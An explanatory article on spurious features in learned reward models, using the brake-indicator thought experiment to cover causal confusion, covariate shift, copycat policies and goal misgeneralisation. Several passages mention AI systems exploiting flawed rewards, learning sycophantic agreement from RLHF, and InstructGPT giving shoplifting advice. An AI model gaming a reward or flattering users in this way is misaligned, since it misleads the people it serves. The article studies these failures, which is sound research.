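# Spurious features in reward learning: the brake-indicator example and why such reward models are brittle

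## The brake-indicator example and the ideas it needs

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods for giving a computer system a goal that nobody has managed to write down. A program fits a function, usually called a reward model, to data on how people behave or which of two outcomes they prefer. The reward model assigns a number to each situation and action, and engineers train a second program to act so that its total is as high as possible. A reward model can go wrong by rewarding a spurious feature, which is something that accompanied what people wanted in the data but was not part of the reason they wanted it.

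The standard example comes from *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020), which adapted it from a case about imitation in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). An agent watches a person drive and tries to work out what the person values. An indicator on the dashboard lights up whenever the driver brakes, so the agent learns to "assign positive reward to braking when the brake indicator is ...". Michaud and colleagues point out that the light correlates with reward but is not why the human is braking, and that a policy trained on this reward "would likely be unsafe". The example is a thought experiment; the paper's experiments, on small grid worlds and Atari games, concern ways of inspecting reward models.

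A driver brakes because of a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, and pressing the pedal switches on the brake light. The hazard, the braking and the light therefore appear together in every recording, although the light plays no part in the decision to brake. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still presents the imitation-learning version of this example as a classic, and treats the hazard as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light.

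Michaud and colleagues call reward models of this kind "brittle" because the correlations they rely on "may break down in novel situations". A brittle model can still score almost every moment correctly on recordings of ordinary, competent driving, since the indicator light and sensible braking coincide there. It makes errors when they don't coincide. For example, it gives no reward to a car with a dead indicator bulb that stops in front of a child, but it rewards a car that brakes needlessly on an empty motorway, because braking turns on the light.

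### States, actions, policies and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the terms using a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, such as "heater on below 70". The thermostat starts by switching at random and, over many attempts, gradually shifts towards rules that earn more reward.

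For the car, the state includes the view of the road, the speed and the dashboard, and the actions are steering, accelerating and braking. A sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and the policy is trained to maximise the average total reward over its trajectories. Training therefore favours any behaviour that the reward function scores highly, even if nobody wanted that behaviour.

A thermostat's reward can be written in one line because the goal is a temperature reading. Board games and video games are nearly as easy because they come with a score. Many other tasks are harder, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and something other than a scrambled egg may well satisfy a simple formula. Driving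 is also hard because a driver wants several things at once and it is difficult to say exactly how to trade them off, as *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng) pointed out early on. The true reward, meaning the score that would express what people want, has to weigh progress against collisions, the law, fuel, wear, passengers' comfort and the interests of everyone outside the vehicle.

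That list is from Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021). Their paper, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, also checked how well researchers had written driving rewards by hand. For nine published reward functions, Knox and colleagues could calculate the total reward of two simple trajectories. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination; in the other, it stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. The other two ranked the pair correctly, but even the strictest of the nine would have allowed a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimated for legally drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by road standards. Even so, these results explain why people would rather infer a reward from human drivers than write one by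 hand.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recordings of an expert and looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour would be the best available. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts it with behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly without recovering a reward. Recovering the reward is useful because the reward should carry over to situations the expert never demonstrated. For example, a system that has learned a driver's goals can work out what to do on an unfamiliar road. A reward that depends on the brake indicator loses this advantage.

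Abbeel and Ng simplified the search for a reward function by assuming that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a car, the reward might be one weight times the distance to the vehicle ahead, plus another weight times the speed, and so on. Learning then means finding weights that account for the expert's driving.

Many different rewards can explain the same driving, a problem that Ng and Russell called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere, so every way of driving, including the expert's, is optimal. Abbeel and Ng proved that their method still yields a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, even if it never recovers that reward. But the guarantee applies to the environment in which the expert was driving. According to *Inferring Transferable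 Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), demonstrations from one fixed environment are consistent with a whole family of rewards under the standard assumptions, whereas demonstrations under two sufficiently different dynamics (the rules by which actions change the state) can identify the reward. Demonstrations from a fleet of identically wired cars cover only one set of rules linking the pedal to the light.

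### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not demonstrate, so Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. Their program fitted a reward model to the answers while training a policy against the current version of that model. The policy's behaviour supplied new clips to compare. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which has no obvious reward formula.

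To turn choices into numbers, the method needs an assumption about how choices depend on reward. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of clips A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))].

Suppose the car brakes for a pedestrian in clip A and the reward model gives the clip a total of 3, while in clip B the car keeps its speed and the total is 1. The difference is 2, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 88 per cent. Totals of 103 and 101 would give the same prediction, since only the difference matters. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. Here it is about 0.13 if the person picks A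 and 2.13 if the person picks B.

Christiano and colleagues corrected for carelessness by assuming that one answer in ten is random. This lowers the 88 per cent prediction to 84 per cent and caps the prediction at 95 per cent, however large the difference in reward.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the formula as a local approximation to a complex process and does not treat human values as literally a single number. It also warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of value, and recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held back from training, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to.

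A comparison also records only which clip the person preferred, not why. If the dashboard is visible, the better clip above shows a pedestrian, a car that stops in time and a glowing indicator, and the label is the same whichever of these led the person to prefer it.

### Causal features, spurious features and distribution shift

A causal feature is a property of the situation or behaviour that determines the true reward, such as whether somebody is in the car's path. A spurious feature, such as the brake indicator, correlates with the true reward in the training data but does not determine it. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) calls such features "nuisance" variables and gives two ways the correlation can arise. The spurious and causal features may share a cause, or the data may have been collected in a lopsided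 way. The paper adds that a variable can be causal in one context and not in another. For example, the indicator light is causal when a mechanic is testing the dashboard.

Unscrewing the bulb changes neither the road nor what the passengers want, so a sound reward model should give the same score as before. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) states this requirement, which it calls causal invariance, for reward models that grade language models' answers. The spurious features in that setting include the length and style of a response.

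*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents a test case that closely resembles the car. An agent crosses a grid to reach a goal square while carrying a glass of water, which ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stands still. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water is a good sign that it has arrived. But the agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere. The brake light is also a by-product of the agent's own action, so a policy that is rewarded for it can produce it at will.

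The training distribution is the range of situations in the reward model's training data, together with how often each occurs. Distribution shift is any difference between this distribution and the situations in which the model is later used. Examples include a failed bulb and a new dashboard layout. The policy itself also causes shift, because a car that brakes in odd places creates situations that no human driver recorded. The situations that arise when a policy acts make up its policy-induced distribution.

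### Three faults that look alike

Suppose a self-driving car behaves dangerously although its training went smoothly. Its engineers may have written a bad reward by hand or fitted one to human data. Or the reward may have been right, but the policy learned the wrong goal anyway.

Hand-written rewards often fail because someone deliberately chose a feature that only correlates with good behaviour. Knox and colleagues found a published driving reward that penalised changing lanes, presumably because steady driving tends to be good driving. The penalty also discourages the car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. At least the mistake is visible in the formula, where anyone can read it and object.

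In the brake-indicator example, the fitting procedure, rather than a person, gave weight to the light. The learned function may have millions of parameters, and the usual check, measuring error on test data, may not reveal that it relies on the light. Tien and colleagues use the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward has low error on test data but leads to poor true reward when a policy optimises it.

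Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a policy keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal, even though its training rewards were correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which only reaching a coin earns points. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent dodged obstacles as skilfully as before but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports later maze experiments in which policies steered a mouse to a corner instead of the cheese, although reaching the corner itself had never earned a reward.

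Scoring the bad behaviour with the training reward is one way to tell these faults apart. In CoinRun, running past the coin earns nothing, so the reward was sound and the policy was at fault. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a starker case, in which an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When paired with a partner that took a wrong order, it kept following and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe that reward. The brake-indicator reward would fail the same check because it gives needless braking a high score, so a policy that brakes needlessly is doing what it was trained to do.

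A badly learned reward resembles both goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. For the policy trained on it, the reward is a wrong specification, like a bad hand-written formula. But the error arises much as goal misgeneralisation does, because several functions fit the training data and disagree elsewhere. Both faults can also occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a system may receive an imperfect goal and then generalise badly from it. Published classifications do not always separate hand-written from learned rewards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists under goal misspecification an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators without making them more often correct.

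Sometimes the evidence does not show which fault occurred. InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected goal misgeneralisation, because training had probably included few harmful questions. But the people comparing answers had instructions to put helpfulness first and may have preferred such advice, in which case the reward was at fault. One of InstructGPT's authors guessed that people had judged these questions inconsistently, some favouring the harmful answer and others not. Shah and colleagues left the case open.

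## The original example: a car that imitates its driver

The original brake-indicator example is about imitation and involves no reward. De Haan and colleagues imagined two neural networks trained by behaviour cloning to predict a human driver's actions from a camera image. Model A's image shows the road through the windscreen and also the dashboard. Model B has the same design and receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low error on the recordings, but only model B drives well on the road. It brakes for pedestrians, while model A has learned to brake only when the brake light is on.

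Model A drove worse even though it had more information. De Haan and colleagues treat this as the telltale sign of "causal misidentification", their term for a cloned policy failing because it has misidentified the causes of the expert's actions. Later papers mostly call it causal confusion.

Model A can look so good on recordings because the light nearly always matches the driver's braking. Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second and, in one minute, the driver brakes twice for three seconds each time. The light comes on one frame after the driver presses the pedal and goes off one frame after the driver releases it. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on is then wrong in four frames out of 600, one at the start and one at the end of each braking, so it agrees with the driver 99.3 per cent of the time. But if this policy takes over a car whose light is off, it will never brake,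 because only braking turns the light on.

### Observing the light and setting it by hand

De Haan and colleagues explain the mistake with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. Each observation consists of many variables, such as the pedestrian's position, the car's speed and the state of the light. Some of these variables have an arrow to the driver's action, but the state of the light does not.

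The graph also has arrows from the previous observation and action to every variable in the present observation. A pedestrian who was in the road a moment ago is probably still there, so the driver keeps braking. The light is on now because the driver pressed the pedal a moment ago. The light and the present braking therefore have a common history, which the paper calls a confounder, a shared cause that makes two things occur together although neither causes the other.

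The correlation holds as long as a human drives, and equally well in recordings held out for testing. Once the policy drives, the light shows what the policy itself did a moment ago, which is useful only if the policy was already braking at the right times.

To separate causes from correlates, one has to intervene. In the do-operator notation of causal inference, do(light on) means that somebody switches the light on by hand, whatever the pedal is doing. In the graph, this deletes every arrow into the light and leaves the rest in place. In the one-minute recording above, the driver is braking in 58 of the 60 frames in which the light is on, so P(brake | light on) is about 97 per cent. If a passenger rigged the bulb to stay lit, the driver would still brake in only 60 of the 600 frames, so P(brake | do(light on)) is 10 per cent. The gap between the two numbers shows that the light predicts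 braking but does not cause it. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner can answer all questions about interventions correctly only if it has the right causal graph.

Statistics on the recordings alone may not be enough to find that graph. In MountainCar, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input gives about the expert's action. The figures were 0.377 and 0.707 bits for the two true state variables and 0.654 bits for the previous action, which they had added as an input but which did not influence the expert. Given the previous state and action, all three fell below 0.03 bits, because the past almost fully determines the present. Anyone using a standard test for causes would therefore have concluded that nothing in the observation affected the expert's action.

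### Experiments with the previous action

In its main experiments, the paper replaced the brake light with another irrelevant input, the expert's previous action. The tasks were MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In each task, one policy received the previous action, either as an extra number in its input or as a symbol drawn on the game screen. A comparison policy received random noise in place of the number, or the game screen without the symbol. Both policies used the same network design and demonstrations.

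All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. In MountainCar, Hopper and Pong, the comparison policies approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. The policies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the extra symbol had a lower validation loss than the one without it but earned less reward, so choosing between them by validation loss would have selected the worse player.

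These results show that networks will use such a cue when an experimenter plants one. De Haan and colleagues took an example where nobody had planted a cue from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). Wang, Devin and colleagues trained policies to imitate the navigation system in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, using 2.5 million frames from the game. The policies received the view from the car and a generated overhead view of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In some versions, the overhead view also showed where the car had recently been. During tests, the game's AI took over whenever the car had been stuck for 30 seconds.

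| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Average distance between interventions (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions per 100 m | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions per 100 m | 6.49 | 3.38 |

"Perplexity" here is the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions. If the logarithms are natural, the policy with history typically gave the expert's action a probability of about 43 per cent, against 37 per cent for the policy without history. The policy with history predicted the expert better but drove little more than half as far between interventions. The pattern was the same in a version whose overhead view always had north at the top, where the distances were 96.70 with history and 235.85 without.

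Wang and colleagues attribute this to behaviour cloning's tendency to overfit the expert's data distribution, while De Haan and colleagues call it strong evidence of causal misidentification. The numbers fit both explanations, since they do not measure which parts of the history the policy relied on, and collision rates varied widely between runs.

### The objection: covariate shift driven by feedback

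Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, agree that this failure occurs but reject the explanation given for it. They attribute it to covariate shift, the kind of distribution shift in which the inputs change but the right response to each input stays the same. The shift comes from feedback, because the policy's actions affect its later inputs. If a car brakes by mistake, its previous action at the next step is "braking", so a policy that relies on the previous action brakes again, and the car ends up in situations the expert never produced.

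They argue against a causal reading because the supposed confounder is visible. Two variables are unconfounded if seeing one and setting it lead to the same prediction for the other. The light on its own fails this test, as the 97 and 10 per cent above show. But the policy receives the whole image. If the image shows a pedestrian in front of the car, the driver brakes whether the light is on or off, and whether the pedal or a passenger lit it. Spencer and colleagues conclude that behaviour cloning would find the right rule, given unlimited data that cover every situation and a model flexible enough to express the expert's policy. They attribute failures to too little data or too restricted a model. The recordings do contain frames that distinguish the two rules, with a pedestrian ahead and the light still off, but these are so rare that getting them wrong adds little to the learner's total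 error.

Small errors can then compound. If a cloned policy errs with probability ε at each step on the expert's states, its total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε, because one early mistake may lead to mistakes at every later step. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 10, compared with 0.1 if the mistakes did not compound.

The proposed correction reweights the demonstrations. Each recorded state counts in proportion to

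w(s) = ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s),

where ρ is the frequency with which the learner or the expert visits state s. If frames with a pedestrian ahead and the light off make up 0.3 per cent of the driver's recordings but 3 per cent of what the learner meets, each of them counts ten times. The weights depend on the policy and the policy on the weights, so the method alternates between running the policy in a simulator and refitting it. It needs no further help from the expert. But the expert must have visited, at least occasionally, every state that the learner reaches. Spencer and colleagues prove that the correction stops errors from compounding when this holds and the estimated weights are accurate. They had little chance to demonstrate it, because plain cloning already came close to the expert on most of the standard benchmarks they tried.

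The two diagnoses imply different remedies. If the learner has mistaken the causes, more recordings of the same kind may not help, but hiding the light or intervening on it should. De Haan and colleagues therefore proposed searching for the true causes through targeted intervention. If the problem is covariate shift and the learner observes every relevant variable, more data and a better model should be enough, and seeing the previous action should do no lasting harm.

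Some of the evidence favours the second account. Spencer and colleagues found that adding the previous action to the input in MountainCar raised the average score from −107.8 to −105.4, compared with −99.6 for the expert. Scores fell for two simulated walking robots, from 5,349 to 4,451 and from 3,353 to 2,919, but the spread between runs was larger than either drop. In an appendix, de Haan and colleagues report further evidence from generative adversarial imitation learning, in which the policy practises in the environment until its behaviour resembles the expert's. On Hopper, this method did about equally well with and without the previous action, although it needed many more trials. Practice exposes a policy to the consequences of its own mistakes, and cloning lacks this exposure according to the covariate-shift account.

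### When the driver knows something the camera misses

Spencer and colleagues concede that if something outside the learner's input influences the expert, the causal diagnosis is correct and cloning can fail even with unlimited data. For example, a driver might brake because of a siren that the camera cannot record. The brake light is then the only sign of the siren in the image, so predicting braking from the light makes the best use of the model's input.

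Choudhury and Bagnell, who co-wrote the paper, later worked on this case with others. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy et al., 2022) uses a game with several levers, one of which is correct in each round. The expert knows which lever is correct and usually pulls it. The learner doesn't know and gets only unreliable feedback after each pull.

Suppose there are five levers, the expert pulls the correct one nine times in ten, and the feedback is right seven times in ten. The learner pulls a lever at random and the feedback is negative. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this lever is correct should fall from 20 per cent to about 10. But a cloned policy has learned only from the expert's histories, so it treats its own random pull as the expert's choice. Since the expert rarely pulls a wrong lever, the policy's estimate rises instead to about 79 per cent.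 The policy will probably pull the same lever again, which strengthens the error.

Swamy and colleagues call this latching. In one of their simulations, the cloned policy was still repeating its first random choice after 2,000 steps, so it succeeded in only one round in five. With slightly different noise levels, cloning could match the expert. Methods that learn while acting matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The correct calculation treats the learner's past actions as interventions, do(a), which carry no information about what the expert knew. De Haan and colleagues, whose work Swamy and colleagues criticized, had also used the do-operator.

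How much of the dispute remains depends on what counts as hidden. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, note that the original account implicitly assumes no hidden variables, but that its spurious correlations can still be modeled as caused by hidden confounders. They treat both sides' settings as special cases of one framework. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) separates two easily confused questions: how the expert's action would change if somebody set the state, and how the learned policy would behave if the data were generated differently. De Haan and colleagues began with the first question and their critics with the second. The critics are right that nothing prevents a learner from finding the correct rule when the car has a clear view of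 the pedestrian. When the camera misses part of what the driver knows, as real cameras often do, the causal account is stronger.

### Inertia and copycat policies

Driving policies have a well-known fault that resembles the brake-indicator example but doesn't require an indicator on the dashboard. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) call it the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. Their policies received one camera image and the car's speed as input. In the training recordings, a car stopped at a red light, for example, is nearly always still stopped a moment later. The policies learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so they stopped too often and had difficulty starting again.

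Codevilla and colleagues trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of simulated driving and counted test runs that failed because the car had stood still, with no throttle applied, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose with the amount of data. The researchers explain that extra hours of ordinary driving add far more waiting than starting, so the variety of the data hardly grows. The rise therefore doesn't refute the covariate-shift account, under which more data should solve the problem only if they cover all the relevant situations. Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

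The copycat problem is more general. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) expect it when two conditions hold: the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated, and the learner can work out the previous action from its recent observations. For example, a car waiting at a red light brakes at every step until the light turns green, then accelerates at every step. A policy that repeats the previous action matches the expert at every step except the one where the car sets off, but if that policy were driving, the car would never set off.

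To measure copying, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict each action from the preceding nine. In all six simulated robot tasks, the cloned policies were easier to predict than the experts they imitated. On Hopper, the prediction error was 0.00860 for the expert and 0.00107 for the cloned policy. One simulated walker fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some running robots never started. The more predictable a policy was relative to its expert, the worse it tended to perform. In five of the six tasks, however, policies that saw two successive observations beat those that saw only one. Past observations revealed speeds that a single observation did not, so they could both help and mislead the same policy.

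*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found the familiar over-copying of past actions in policies trained by regression. But diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, made too little use of past actions. Training them to predict past actions along with future ones improved their performance. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) found that this did not always work for policies with long histories, and that part of the benefit came from another step in the training recipe, freezing the part of the network that processes images.

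A drone experiment from November 2026 is unusually similar to switching the light by hand, except that the experimenter changes the policy's input and observes the policy's response. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, trained a policy to imitate an expert pilot on about 5.5 million frames of simulated forest flight. The policy's typical error on frames kept back from training was 0.02 metres per second, but it failed all 60 test missions. Its inputs included the last velocity command. When Lee replaced that command with one from a different frame, the policy's output changed by 0.85 metres per second. Swapping the camera image or the destination changed it by only 0.01, so the policy was repeating its last command and making almost no use of either.

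Hiding the last command did not solve the problem, because the policy began copying the drone's measured velocity instead. Masking the dashboard worked for model B because the thought experiment has only one misleading cue. The first successes came with DAgger, a method in which the expert labels the situations the learner gets into. The policies succeeded on 21.1 per cent of 180 missions after the first round but 12.8 per cent after the second, and they still copied on the expert's frames.

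Another robotics paper from the same month, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026), says of the dispute that Spencer and colleagues had "even denied" the causal problem. It calls the family of failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem", whichever name one prefers for them. Each case has so far needed either its own fix or repeated, expensive questions to an expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another.

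In Guo and colleagues' own case, a small network learns to correct a large robot model from moments when a human operator takes over. The training target is the operator's action minus the large model's action. If the small network also receives the large model's action as an input, it can cancel that action and try to produce the operator's whole movement. Guo and colleagues prove that the correction task is then mathematically the same as cloning the operator from scratch, and they add that no amount of data removes this shortcut. A clone trained on unlimited data could still be excellent, but the shortcut does harm here because the small network has only a handful of takeovers to learn from, which is close to what Spencer and colleagues had argued. Guo and colleagues therefore left the large model's action out of the input. On a real socket-insertion task, their complete method raised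 the success rate from 10.0 to 53.3 per cent with two hours of human data.

### From an imitated action to a learned reward

All these policies output actions directly. Such a policy may react wrongly to the brake light, but nothing in its training favours having the light on. The drone repeated its last command because it had no better rule for the situations it drifted into, not because it gained anything by doing so.

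If a reward model makes the same mistake, the policy trained on it is rewarded for turning the light on. A car trained this way has a reason to brake needlessly, whereas model A, which starts with its light off, never brakes.

This also makes the covariate shift harder to correct. Reweighting works only if the human driver has at least occasionally visited the states the learner reaches. A cloned policy strays from the states the driver visited by making errors, but a policy trained on a learned reward is optimized to leave them whenever the reward model gives a higher score to something no driver ever did.

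## Why fitting the data puts weight on the indicator

A reward model can come to reward the brake light through ordinary fitting, with no error in the code. In the simplest case, the reward for braking is a weighted sum of two features,

R = w_h·h + w_l·l,

where h measures how urgently the road calls for braking and l is the state of the light. The true reward has w_l = 0. A fitted reward can differ from it for several reasons, and more data would help with only some of them.

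### A light that never parts from the hazard

Suppose h and l are each 0 or 1 and are equal in every recording. The reward is then (w_h + w_l)·h, so the data determine only the sum of the weights. If people's choices imply a sum of 2, the pairs (2, 0), (0, 2) and (5, −3) predict every comparison equally well. Statisticians call such weights non-identifiable because more data of this kind cannot determine them.

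The split between the two weights then depends on something other than the data. Engineers often add a ridge penalty, a multiple of w_h² + w_l², to keep the weights small. Among pairs that sum to 2, (1, 1) gives the smallest value of w_h² + w_l², which is 2, compared with 4 for (2, 0), so the penalty splits the weight equally. Half of the reward for braking now depends on the indicator. The split also depends on the units. If the software records a lit indicator as 3 instead of 1, the indicator's share of the reward rises from a half to nine tenths, because a larger input needs a smaller weight to produce the same reward, and a smaller weight adds less to the penalty.

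*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025), a causal analysis of reward models for language models, includes a condition that rules this out, called positivity, which requires every combination of the relevant features to have some chance of occurring. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also assume that each recorded preference is the one the person would give for that pair, and that no hidden trait of the person affects both the texts shown and the judgement. Under these assumptions, preference data determine the difference in reward between any two responses. Real data can come close to violating positivity. Complete answers are rarely short, for example, so there are few answers from which to learn how much people value completeness and brevity separately.

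Positivity fails completely in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences. Labellers judged answers to requests for help by their helpfulness, and answers to prompts meant to provoke harmful responses by their harmlessness, so the type of prompt always matches the labeller's objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three reward models on such data, giving each model the objective as an input. They tested the models on mismatched cases, such as a provocation judged for helpfulness, using labels that other researchers had generated. All three models scored just under 55 per cent, where guessing would score 50. Accuracy on these cases rose as the training data included more mismatches.

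When two features are strongly but imperfectly correlated, their weights are still identifiable, but estimating them takes more data. In a linear regression with two features whose correlation is ρ, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated. Reaching the same precision therefore takes about five times as many examples at a correlation of 0.9 and about fifty times as many at 0.99.

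Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on UltraFeedback, a collection of language-model answers with scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and varied the correlation between the two in the training data. They trained the reward models only on the texts and the resulting preferences.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation (%) | Accuracy with a negative correlation (%) |
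|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3 | 64.5 |
| 0.3 | 68.3 | 62.0 |
| 0.6 | 67.8 | 59.7 |
| 0.9 | 67.6 | 57.8 |

The ordinary test barely reveals the problem, since accuracy in the middle column falls by less than two points. In the full UltraFeedback dataset, the correlation is 0.63. Both features are causal in this experiment, so the models gave the wrong weights to two relevant features rather than rewarding an irrelevant one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the loss as a statistical problem that unlimited data would in principle remove.

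### A light that is easier to read than the road

Unlimited data would not help if the camera shows the reward model the hazard less clearly than the driver saw it. Suppose h now has mean zero and variance 1. The camera reading is h plus noise of variance 1. The light reading is h plus noise of variance 0.1, because the driver sees the road well and brakes accordingly. The two noises are independent of each other and of h, and the reward model must estimate h from both readings.

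The best linear estimate weights each reading by its precision, which is one divided by its noise variance. The camera's precision is 1 and the light's is 10. Knowing in advance that h has variance 1 contributes another 1, for a total of 12. The estimate is therefore

ĥ = (1/12)·camera + (10/12)·light,

with an expected squared error of 1/12. Without the light, the best estimate is half the camera reading, with an error of 1/2. Ignoring the light would make the error six times as large.

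The fit is statistically correct. Much more data from the same kind of driving would give the same weights, and the model that uses the light would do better on held-out recordings. If all these quantities are normally distributed, fitting a Bradley–Terry model to comparisons changes the size of the weights but keeps their ratio of one to ten.

A better camera reduces the weight on the light:

| Camera noise variance | Weight on camera | Weight on light | Error with light | Error without light |
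|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.833 | 0.083 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.048 | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 0.901 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weight on the indicator light falls to zero only when the camera is perfect. In the third row, the light barely improves the estimate but still receives a weight of 0.09. Spencer and colleagues argue that a learner with enough data would find the right rule. Their argument applies to the last row, where the learner sees everything the driver sees.

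At the other extreme, the camera doesn't record the cause at all, as with the siren in the previous section. The light then gets a weight of 10/11, and the error is 1/11 instead of 1. Tien and colleagues' causal diagram includes such features, which affect people's preferences but are missing from the learner's input. Their simulated feeding robot provides an example.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that leaving out any cause of the reward leads to omitted-variable bias. Suppose a siren raises the value of braking by 4 and, among moments when the road looks the same, is 50 percentage points more likely when the indicator light is on than when it is off. A linear fit that omits the siren then gives the light a weight of 4 × 0.5 = 2.

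The missing cause can also be a fact about the person judging. In an example from the same paper, medical experts ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon and tend to like them. Other users ask simpler questions and get simpler answers. A reward model trained without information about who is asking may learn to reward the jargon itself, even in answers to people who cannot follow it.

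### Labellers who favour the light themselves

In all these cases, people judged the driving by the right features. But a person comparing video clips may prefer one because its glowing indicator is reassuring. The light is then a cause of the label, so an accurate model of the labels has to include it, even though it isn't part of the true reward.

For example, suppose two clips show equally good driving and people choose the one with the lit indicator 60 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the light must add ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, to the clip's reward. The reward model will therefore prefer a clip with a lit indicator to one with better driving and no lit indicator, as long as the better driving adds less than 0.41. Collecting choices from more labellers with the same taste would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise.

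Agreement with the user may play the indicator's role in preference data for language models. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues analysed existing human preferences and found that people more often preferred responses that matched a user's views. People could also prefer agreement without being biased, because users are often right. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, avoid this ambiguity by counting only agreement with a false belief that the prompt states or implies. They argue that training a policy can amplify a tendency to agree but does not create it. The tendency must therefore come from the learned reward, which reflects the people who supplied the comparisons.

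### A light that is easier to learn

The weighted sum above assumes that h and l are known, but a neural network has to compute them from pixels. The indicator is a small patch that is always in the same place and has two states. Pedestrians differ in size, posture and clothing, and may be half hidden behind a van. A network can therefore learn to detect the indicator long before it can recognise a hazard.

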